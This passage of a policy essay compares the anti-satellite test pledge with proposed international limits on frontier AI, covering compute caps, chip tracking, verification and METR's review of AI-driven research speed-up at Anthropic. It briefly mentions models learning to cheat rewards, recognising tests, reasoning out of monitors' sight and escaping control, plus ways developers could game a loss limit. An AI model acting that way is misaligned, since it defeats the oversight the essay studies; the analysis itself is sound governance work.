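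The number sixteen follows from the training limits. Under realistic conditions an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate a run of 10²² operations takes about a week, and one of 10²⁴ takes two years. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore reach the level that requires approval, but reaching the prohibited level would be impractical.

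Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because few companies can make them, and TSMC of Taiwan has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the agreement.

Limiting computing alone would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing required has historically fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on more efficient AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical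 diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal.

To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers would receive protection and, if necessary, asylum. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, so Scher and colleagues think governments could keep track of a large share of the relevant people.

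The draft also allows the use of force. If a state or company works towards superintelligence, parties would normally begin with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even in a country that had never joined the agreement. Using force against a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of war the agreement is partly meant to prevent.

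### What would weaken the agreement

Scher and colleagues believe their plan would have been enough if governments had adopted it in 2025, when it was written, but they list several developments that would weaken it. A single invention can suddenly cut the computing needed for training. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold, or about two years of ordinary progress. Future models may also get more of their ability from the computing they use while answering questions, which a limit on training does not cover. A completely different approach to AI might need few specialised chips, and a small team could pursue it in secret.

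Delay would also let chips spread to more places and give governments time to build secret data centres. Models might become good enough at AI research to find more efficient training methods, in which case inspectors would have to monitor what existing models do. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable of contributing much to such research. That assumption is less safe now that AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies.

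The draft also lets governments keep their chips, so a state that broke the agreement might need little time to build a dangerous model. Destroying the chips and chip factories would lengthen that time to perhaps a decade or more, but would also end most of the benefits of AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the best balance.

### Deciding when to lift the limit

A ban on destroying satellites in tests can last forever while sacrificing little, because nobody needs such tests. A limit on training compute also prevents people from building useful and safe models, so governments will want to know when they can lift it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how an agreement might settle this by looking at earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. None sets out conditions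 under which the treaty has achieved its purpose and should end. They mainly set the rules for a state that wants to leave early.

Finke compared seven possible conditions for relaxing a limit. His most important criterion was accuracy, meaning whether the condition shows that the danger has fallen. He also asked whether all parties could verify that someone had met the condition, and how much it would leave each state to decide for itself.

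| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the limit stays | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed period, then a vote on extension | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
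| A condition that the parties specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High |

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for lifting the limit, but it is difficult to define. One possibility is to require a capable model that resists attempts to make it produce harmful material. In an experiment Finke describes, Zou and colleagues tested a system's defences for 3,000 hours, and no tester defeated it on all ten test cases. When they opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. An absence of incidents is easier to check but easier to manipulate, since someone who wanted the limit to continue could cause an incident. It would also be weak evidence about the safety of the more powerful models that developers would build once the limit was gone.

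Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on them in that time, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. After extraordinary events, a state could withdraw with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a large AI data centre.

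Under this plan, a government that wants the limit to end could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait. The draft by Scher and colleagues has the opposite problem. It has no end date, and raising the limits requires consensus between the United States and China, so either could keep them in place indefinitely. A state that left would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. These terms make an agreement harder to leave, but they also make states less willing to sign it.

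Finke also considers limits that would not need to be relaxed, such as a ban on models that can copy themselves or carry out advanced cyberattacks without human help. Such a rule would target the dangerous ability directly and leave other models alone. But nobody has yet defined levels of ability that developers could not get around, and governments might disagree about which abilities are too valuable to forbid.

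### The cost and the difficulty of agreeing

Supporters of act bans reply that capability limits forbid a great deal of legitimate work and that governments are unlikely to accept them. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to accept such an agreement. The United States also rejects bans on technologies in space. The anti-satellite pledge has at least attracted members, and a capability limit would have no effect unless governments adopted it.

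The agreement would allow people to keep using existing AI systems, and the technical body could exempt projects such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the training limit. Society would lose the benefits of more capable general models, though perhaps only for a time. This would still be a large sacrifice, since the halt might last decades, and whether it is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

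Scher and colleagues argue that, although agreement is difficult, governments will accept strict limits once they understand the danger. The history of nuclear weapons offers some support. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. In the following years, many states agreed to let international inspectors into their nuclear facilities, a degree of outside control that Finke calls unprecedented. But those governments had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. An agreement on superintelligence would require governments to act before any comparable disaster.

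Capability limits also do not always last. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the United States later withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could build up to the agreement they propose in stages, the first of which includes act bans. The United States and China would promise not to use AI for certain purposes, and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, financial systems or elections. They would begin tracking chips at the same time and negotiate limits on training later. This order makes agreement easier, but chips spread and training becomes cheaper in the meantime. If the early stages took several years, the limit on computing might no longer work by the time governments reached it.

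## The case that the pledge was too cheap to serve as a model

Supporters of capability limits think the anti-satellite pledge forbids too little. A sceptic can accept its narrow scope and still doubt that it is useful evidence about AI, because the states that made it did not need the tests they gave up. Governments will renounce an act that is nearly useless to them, but much of what worries people about AI is very useful to the companies and governments that do it.

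Observers noted immediately that the United States was giving up little by making the pledge. The Space Review's *A small ban of ASATs, a giant leap for space security?*, published a week after the announcement, found "little practical impact" on the United States, which had announced no plans for the kind of test it had pledged not to conduct. Bleddyn Bowen, who studies space policy at the University of Leicester, welcomed the pledge but called it "quite a modest move". The Pentagon also supported it. Nine months earlier, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had made limiting long-lived debris one of five principles for the department's work in space, according to Secure World Foundation.

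### Why destroying a satellite has little military value

In its August 2026 essay, the Federation of American Scientists gives four reasons why a destructive test does little for the state that conducts it. The most familiar is that the debris threatens satellites the state's own armed forces rely on. A state that depends less on space might accept this risk, but the test could still alienate allies and partners that depend on satellites.

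A country that tests an anti-satellite weapon also cannot hide its responsibility, so it can expect political isolation. The test makes a poor threat because a government trying to intimidate one rival endangers everyone else's satellites and antagonizes countries it did not mean to threaten.

A test also reveals little that rivals don't already know. Governments can judge each other's interceptors from military parades, published assessments and how missile defences perform in current wars. Finally, a country can check its own weapon by practising on missiles and running simulations. The Federation adds that the United States would almost certainly not have made its pledge if it had doubted its ability to disrupt its rivals' satellites in wartime.

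Anti-satellite missiles may also be losing value. Secure World Foundation points out that armed forces increasingly spread their work across large networks of satellites, so destroying one satellite achieves less. No state has used a direct-ascent missile against another state's satellite.

The Federation concludes that states should ban tests that create debris, including tests of weapons launched from orbit. It hopes that stressing how little the tests are worth will make negotiations easier, because states could give them up without giving up missile defence. This is a good argument for a ban, but if it is right, the ban is a poor guide to what states will do when they have more to lose.

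### Why the same facts weaken the comparison with AI

The Federation's essay does not discuss AI, and its four reasons fit badly with the AI activities that cause most concern. One such activity is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, including for AI research. The developer gets faster research, while the possible harm is uncertain and would fall largely on other people. Outsiders may not find out that the model is being used. A company that wants a model to do its research also has to use the model, so it has no equivalent of practising on missiles.

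Training a new frontier model is even less like an anti-satellite test. The test checks a weapon that already exists, whereas training creates the capability. Developers also cannot find out what a new model can do without training it. Companies sell access to their newest models, and a company that waits may lose customers to competitors that do not.

As China and Russia complained in 2022, the United States gave up destructive tests only after it had shown that it could hit a satellite. Payload's *Discussions Continue Over ASAT Testing Ban* reports that Kevin Chilton, a retired American general, compared this with nuclear weapons, arguing that the United States complies voluntarily with the nuclear test ban treaty and still has a credible deterrent. But it had conducted more than a thousand nuclear tests before it stopped. A leading AI developer could likewise give up a practice it no longer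 needed, which might mainly hold back competitors that still needed it.

The pledge is a better model for rules against acts that governments have little interest in, such as letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. A rule against these acts may well be worth having, but its success would be weak evidence that the same governments would accept a rule against training or using their best models.

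### What each side is willing to make binding

The Lowy Institute argues that each side offers binding rules only where it gives up little, and the pledge fits this pattern. It restrains the kind of missile test that China and Russia have run, and the United States gives up little by making it. The treaty that China and Russia propose targets American plans for interceptors in orbit.

The United States hasn't made the rule binding on itself, even though the rule requires it to give up little. The Lowy Institute considers three explanations. The Pentagon may want a free hand, in which case we would expect its officials to have testified against a ban. Congress may have forgotten the issue after a few members sponsored resolutions in 2022. Or the White House may like a promise that it can drop. The last two are hard to tell apart, because the White House has no need to oppose a bill unless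 someone introduces one.

The evidence does not settle why the pledge has not become law. In May 2025 a Pentagon official warned Congress against "unworkable and disingenuous treaties or standards that constrain our freedom of action". The Lowy Institute could not find the Pentagon's view on turning the pledge into law. It thinks the record fits two explanations equally well, that the pledge was forgotten or that officials prefer a promise the White House can drop. In either case, a rule that demands little will not necessarily become law. Few people fight it, but few have a strong reason to work on strengthening it either.

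If AI negotiations follow the same pattern, governments will propose rules that mostly restrain their rivals. A country with fewer advanced chips might favour a ceiling on training compute, and the country with the most might prefer rules about how people use AI. The sceptic would expect the two sides to agree to give up only what neither wanted to do.

*The case for a kinetic anti-satellite test ban*, an article in The Space Review, argues that a test-ban treaty between the United States and China would have real military effects, because countries are reluctant to field weapons they have not tested. That may be true of a new weapon, but both countries have already destroyed a satellite, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks they can prove newer interceptors in other ways. The proposal would also allow tests below roughly 250 to 300 kilometres and would not restrict missile defence.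 It keeps the sacrifice small in order to win China's agreement, as the Lowy Institute's argument would predict.

### The critics who thought the pledge cost too much

Some American critics made nearly the opposite complaint, that the United States had made a concession and got nothing in return. Doug Lamborn, then a senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, called the pledge "completely unnecessary", according to SpaceNews, a trade publication. He also objected that it equated careful American conduct with reckless Chinese and Russian tests. His colleague Mike Rogers said it "mistakes activity for achievement" and would not deter anyone.

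Michael Listner, a space lawyer, developed this complaint in Global Security Review's *Two Years After the ASAT Test Ban*. He regards the pledge as a unilateral concession that the United States could have traded for Russian or Chinese restraint. In his view, making it without getting anything in return suggested that the United States might do the same again. Most of the other states that pledged had neither the weapon nor any plan to acquire it. Listner also fears that Russia and China will describe American missile-defence tests as breaches of the pledge, because missile-defence and anti-satellite technologies are so similar.

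Listner admits that the United States no longer needs destructive tests. He argues that states that build missile defences already have the necessary skills, so destroying a satellite is now a demonstration to others and not a test. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the pledge gave up "something of major significance". A commenter named Loverro replied that the pledge "cost us nothing", because the United States had proved its ability in 2008 and could keep testing in ways that left no debris.

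Listner's remaining complaint is that keeping the option to test has value. The Lowy Institute imagines a Pentagon planner arguing similarly that a weapon nobody may test destructively is hard to trust, and that a Russian or Chinese surprise might make a future president want the tests back. The institute thinks this drawback is small. But if politicians object even to losing an option that their country has no plans to use, they will probably object much more to limits on AI systems that their companies use every day.

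Project 2025's *Mandate for Leadership*, a conservative policy programme that the Heritage Foundation organised for the next Republican administration, repeated the objection and advised against putting arms control understandings for space into effect unilaterally. The Trump administration nevertheless appears to have left the pledge in place. The simplest explanation is that keeping it requires almost no sacrifice, while withdrawing would attract criticism for no immediate benefit.

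### When abstaining pays

A simple inequality, the author's own illustration with invented numbers, can show how much the choice to abstain depends on the value of what is given up. Suppose a state or company with one rival is deciding whether to perform some act. Let *v* be the value of the act to it, *d* the damage the act would do to it, and *r* what it gains if the rival abstains. The rival would abstain anyway with probability *q*, and the actor's own restraint raises that probability by *p*.

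If the actor goes ahead, it can expect *v* − *d* + *q* × *r*. If it abstains, it can expect (*q* + *p*) × *r*. The term *q* × *r* appears in both and cancels out, so abstaining pays when

*d* + *p* × *r* > *v*.

A rival's restraint therefore gives the actor a reason to abstain only to the extent that the actor's own restraint influences the rival. A rival that would have abstained anyway gives the actor no such reason.

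| Kind of act | *v* | *d* | *r* | Abstaining pays when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly useless, like a destructive satellite test | 1 | 2 | any | always |
| Valuable | 10 | 2 | 12 | *p* is above 2/3 |
| Valuable, and the rival's restraint matters more | 10 | 2 | 20 | *p* is above 0.4 |
| Very valuable | 15 | 2 | 12 | never |
| Valuable, but very dangerous to the actor | 10 | 11 | any | always |

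In the first row, the damage alone exceeds the value, so restraint is worthwhile even if it has no influence on the rival (*p* = 0). In the second, restraint is worthwhile only if 2 + 12*p* exceeds 10, which makes the demanding requirement that *p* exceed two thirds. In the fourth, restraint is not worthwhile even if the rival is certain to follow, because 2 + 12 is less than 15.

More rivals make the condition harder to meet. Suppose each rival independently has an 80 per cent chance of following the actor's example, and would otherwise go ahead. With one rival, *p* is 0.8, which meets the condition in the second row. With two rivals, if the actor gains only when both abstain, *p* falls to 0.64, which is just too low.

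The American pledge resembles the first row. The United States made it without a promise from Russia or China, so it would have made sense even if nobody followed. The pledge is therefore weak evidence for AI, because it does not show whether one great power's restraint can change another's behaviour. The absence of destructive tests since 2021 does not show this either, since Russia and China may have had their own reasons to stop. Panda and Silverstein suggested in 2022 that China might lose interest in such tests as it put more of its own satellites into low orbit. In the model, that would be a rise in *d*.

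The last row is the most hopeful for AI. A company that believed its next model would probably escape its control would have reason to stop, whatever its competitors did. So disagreements about whether AI developers will restrain themselves are partly disagreements about how dangerous the developers think their work is. Most developers evidently do not yet think it is dangerous enough to stop.

Among other things, the model leaves out the fact that rivals deal with each other repeatedly. A state that breaks a promise may suffer for it later, which can make restraint worthwhile at a lower *p*. The model also assumes that governments know these quantities precisely, and they don't. A government that overestimates what it would lose by holding back, or underestimates the danger to itself, may go ahead when it should not.

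### Whether a cheap rule builds habits

Defenders of the pledge can accept that it demanded little and argue that easy rules prepare the way for harder ones. Secure World Foundation holds that norms develop when many countries make commitments, vote for resolutions and raise the idea in international discussions. The hope is that governments that have kept easy promises will expect each other to keep harder ones, which would raise *p* in the model.

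The pledge did change the diplomacy at first. According to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*, the United States had often been on the defensive in UN votes on space security until it and its allies began to talk about responsible behaviour instead of how to classify weapons. Thirty-seven states had made the pledge by October 2023, according to the Secure World Foundation.

Growth then nearly stopped. The foundation's list had only one more state in November 2024, and Russia, China and India have not joined. The pledge did not produce steady progress at the UN either. The working group that began in 2022 could not agree on a report, although a smaller group of government experts did in 2024. A new working group spent its first session in April 2025 arguing about procedure, and Raju notes that Russia reportedly raised most of the objections. The group has since moved on to specific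 proposals, including Canada's. Later in 2025 the United States and Israel were the only countries to vote against the General Assembly's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. The United States objected to the resolution's mention of the Chinese and Russian draft treaty.

The clearest evidence against the habit argument comes from states that made the pledge. Until 2025 Britain was the only permanent member of the Security Council that had not actively sought anti-satellite weapons. That year its defence review proposed investing in them, on Earth and in orbit, according to Raju. Germany's new space strategy also reflects a belief that the country needs offensive capabilities. Neither country broke the pledge, which does not cover these weapons, but keeping it did not make either of them less willing to arm in other ways.

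In September 2026 the United States acknowledged for the first time that it has weapons in orbit. General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, said they could defend American forces against "space-enabled attacks". The Arms Control Association reads this as a sign that the Pentagon might use them to disable other countries' satellites. After news broke of China's October test, President Trump said, "We test weapons in space," according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). The Space Force hopes to begin testing its own orbital interceptors in 2028.

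A defender could reply that the pledge was never meant to stop an arms race, and that China's October test reportedly left no dangerous debris. States may now avoid making debris even when they test new weapons, though China may also have acted out of self-interest, since it has many satellites of its own to protect. Four and a half years is a short time for a norm to develop, and an arms race might have gone faster without the pledge. But none of the evidence so far shows a state keeping this easy promise and then accepting a limit on a space weapon it wanted.

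An AI pledge could be a fairer test of the habit argument if the main rivals joined at the start, as the American and Chinese presidents did in their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. That statement also demanded little, but it at least involved the two governments that would need to trust each other under a stricter agreement.

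## Whether outsiders can see a breach

Rivals need less trust when they can see whether the others are keeping a rule. The anti-satellite pledge works without inspectors because a destructive test is almost impossible to hide. Supporters of bans on specific acts hope to find dangerous uses of AI that are nearly as visible, while supporters of capability limits would rather count chips and inspect data centres. Sceptics doubt that outsiders would notice the activities that matter most, such as a company using its best model for research.

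### How outsiders detected the Russian test of 2021

Russia's test on 15 November 2021 left evidence at every stage, starting with the launch. The United States keeps satellites with infrared sensors in high orbits, mainly to warn of a nuclear attack. They watch continuously for the heat of rocket exhaust, and its track shows roughly where a missile came from and where it is heading. Russia had also closed airspace near Plesetsk, its northern launch site, as states normally do before a missile flight.

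Ground radar supplied the next evidence. Satellites follow predictable paths, so radar operators know when each one should come over the horizon. After the test they found a cloud of fragments in place of Cosmos 1408, a Soviet intelligence satellite launched in 1982. Analysts can calculate a fragment's orbit from several measurements and trace it back in time. The fragments all start from the collision, so their orbits meet at one place and time. For Cosmos 1408 that place was about 480 kilometres up. A break-up there minutes after a missile launch from Plesetsk is hard to explain as an accident, such as leftover fuel exploding.

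Analysts then catalogue the fragments. The US military numbers each object it can track reliably and publishes most of the orbits. Cataloguing takes weeks, which is one reason the count of debris from Russia's test rose from 1,500 on the first day to more than 1,800. LeoLabs, an American company with its own radars, detected the fragments separately, so a government without radars can buy confirmation instead of relying on the US government.

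Finally, somebody has to announce the finding. US Space Command named Russia and the satellite, Cosmos 1408, on the day of the test, and Russia's defence ministry admitted the strike the next day. Governments are sometimes slower. After China destroyed its satellite on 11 January 2007, the US government said nothing publicly until Aviation Week broke the story about a week later, and China did not admit the test until 23 January.

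Much of this evidence is missing when a missile hits nothing. US Space Command announced two such Russian flights in 2020, and because they left no fragments, the public had to rely on its word. The pledge permits these flights and forbids only the part of anti-satellite testing that outsiders can see best, which is largely why governments can check it so easily.

Press reports in December 2026 said that Russia would stop reporting its military satellites to the United Nations. Under the Registration Convention, in force since 1976, states tell the UN when and where they launched an object, its basic orbit and its general function. Russia's entries never revealed much, usually only that a military satellite was for the defence ministry's use.

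After the reports end, other countries can still detect a destructive test with launch warning and radar, and their radars can still track the satellites. Outsiders lose Russia's formal acknowledgement that a particular object belongs to it. That could matter when one satellite releases another, or when something in orbit damages a spacecraft and the owner wants to establish who is responsible. The decision therefore makes rules about weapons in orbit harder to check, but has little effect on checking the test pledge.

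### Four ways to check a rule about AI

An AI system's abilities are in its software, so machines that look identical can behave very differently. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a "smart" missile may look the same as a "dumb" one, and they consider four ways around this problem.

The most direct way to detect a breach is to let inspectors examine a weapon's software. States dislike this because an inspector who learns how a weapon works may also learn how to defeat it. If only software separates a permitted system from a forbidden one, the state can install the forbidden version on every machine at once after the inspectors leave. Rebuilding a destroyed missile force, by contrast, takes years. Scharre and Lamberth call inspection a weak solution unless someone solves this problem, perhaps by monitoring the software continuously or by building the permitted function into the hardware.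 Similarly, a developer could show inspectors a frontier model that refuses to attack computer systems, then retrain it or remove its filters.

A second approach restricts physical features that others can observe, such as size, range or payload, regardless of software. States worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missiles because nobody could easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. Such a rule forbids much that is harmless, so it loses the main advantage of an act ban. It also hardly applies to a model that exists only as a file.

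States could instead regulate what AI systems visibly do. This option is the most like the anti-satellite pledge. For example, they could agree on how crewless warships must behave near other ships, whatever software each navy uses. This works at sea because the other navy is watching. It would not work for AI in nuclear command or for a promise to keep humans in control of military decisions, because the relevant behaviour happens inside a headquarters. A software update can also change how a system behaves.

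The last option is to restrict the computing hardware. Large data centres are hard to conceal, and few companies make the chips. But an outsider who finds a data centre still can't tell whether its operator is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

The amount of computing used to train a model is also becoming a poorer guide to what it can do. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the models that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, released in 2026 took less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10²⁵. A much lower ceiling, like the 10²⁴ in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, would leave less room for capable models below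 it, but developers would keep finding ways to train better models with less computing.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, saw part of this problem early. He warned that new laws assumed developers would improve models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, when companies were turning to other methods. He also thought pretraining might be reaching its limits, but in 2026 it improved faster than before, and the other methods improved too.

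Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations. But he also calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments. Counting a company's chips may therefore indicate how fast it can make progress, even if the size of one training run no longer shows how capable the resulting model is.

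### Pretraining loss as a shared limit

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, a measure closer to ability, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

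During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Pretraining loss is the average over many tokens of text the model has not seen before. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 80 per cent has a loss of 0.22. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which is 2 for the first model and 1.25 for the second. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

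The measure is useful because it condenses a broad range of abilities into one number. It has no maximum score, unlike a benchmark, which cannot register further improvement once models answer every question correctly. A developer can also take the measurement before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

Pachocki published the figures for OpenAI's own models, although they help competitors judge where the company stands. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed them for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. OpenAI had measured 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.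 The score on a general index of capabilities did not speed up nearly as much, which suggests that perplexity and general capabilities are only loosely connected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the sudden acceleration might come from the way OpenAI measured perplexity. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admitted the test set was small.

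Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's in return and agreed that loss is useful for research and forecasting. But he wrote that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

First, it cannot reflect what happens after pretraining. Kaplan compared loss with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic calculates itself. The research group Epoch AI designed the index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

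| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so losses can be compared only within a company. Between GPT-4o and o3, loss fell by just 0.002 while the score rose by 22 points. The score of Anthropic's best released model rose about 49 points between June 2024 and autumn 2026, or roughly 20 a year. At that rate, OpenAI's gain was about a year of progress, which a limit on loss would have missed. Across the three Claude models, the score rose 10.5 points, about half a year of progress, with no change in loss.

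GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points worse. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, an illustrative figure, the rule would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan regards loss as a lower bound on a model's ability. A low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a high loss does not show that it is weak.

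Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* studied open-weight models, whose loss anyone can measure. Among models of equal loss, capability still rose 52 per cent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining might also put much more effort into the later stages, which would weaken the limit further.

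The second drawback of relying on Kaplan is that developers could make their loss look worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, train partly for a different objective, or let the test text differ in format from the training text. They would give up almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for low loss. To lower a capability score, a developer would have to make its product worse or lie, and an auditor could catch the lie more easily than an inflated loss.

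*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme way to cheat a perplexity limit. A company could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, its loss would be infinite on any test text containing a Z. An auditor would notice this at once, but would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler tricks, and perhaps train the model a little further to check for hidden abilities. Even then, it may be unclear what counts as cheating, because a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which would also change its loss.

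Nothing comparable happens with satellites, because a state has no legitimate reason to produce 1,500 fragments and cannot disguise them. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because they expect other people to notice the worst cheating, and they think developers could improve the rule over time, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining might push companies towards riskier methods. They could take a smaller pretrained model and put it through much heavier reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach it to cheat. Kaplan offers some preliminary evidence from Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. The company's four latest models scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, in order from the smallest pretrained model to the largest. But the largest was also the best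 at recognising that it was being tested, which may partly explain its low score. A stronger pretrained model may also do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measurements: a capability score taken after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the measurements. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit such evaluators.

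### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR recently showed what an outside evaluator can learn inside an AI company and how much of it the public gets to see. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small team studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which included data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. The team also interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR called the access unprecedented, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself.

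Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. In the team's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on the capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The main estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

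METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change. It subjectively estimated that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up in October. Anthropic's employees disagreed among themselves about the share. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence because finishing one experiment faster does not speed up the whole company.

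AI agents may not be the reason Anthropic's progress sped up. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observed that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that speedup. Anthropic may have had the same burst of progress a year later. METR weighed competing explanations partly with evidence it could not publish, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter.

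METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe where a redaction mattered. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made the work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

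Anthropic's reason is plausible, and it points to a difficulty that the anti-satellite pledge does not have. Publishing a fragment's orbit does not help anyone build a missile, but publishing the figures that would prove how fast a company is moving could also show its competitors how to move faster. The company therefore has a good commercial reason to withhold the best evidence, even when it has nothing else to hide.

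The assessment also shows how hard it is to tell when a company has crossed a line. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets when AI has plausibly doubled the pace of overall progress. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. After reading the METR report, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

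METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. So the company and a well-informed evaluator, looking at much of the same evidence, could not say with confidence whether the models had crossed it, whereas observers can tell when a satellite has been destroyed.

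### What Anthropic published about its unreleased models

Kaplan's article a month later published some of the missing figures. It listed losses from the first Claude model in March 2023 (0.313) to the present, including those of three models that Anthropic had not released.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, released | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2, released | 0.237 | 179.4 |
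| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
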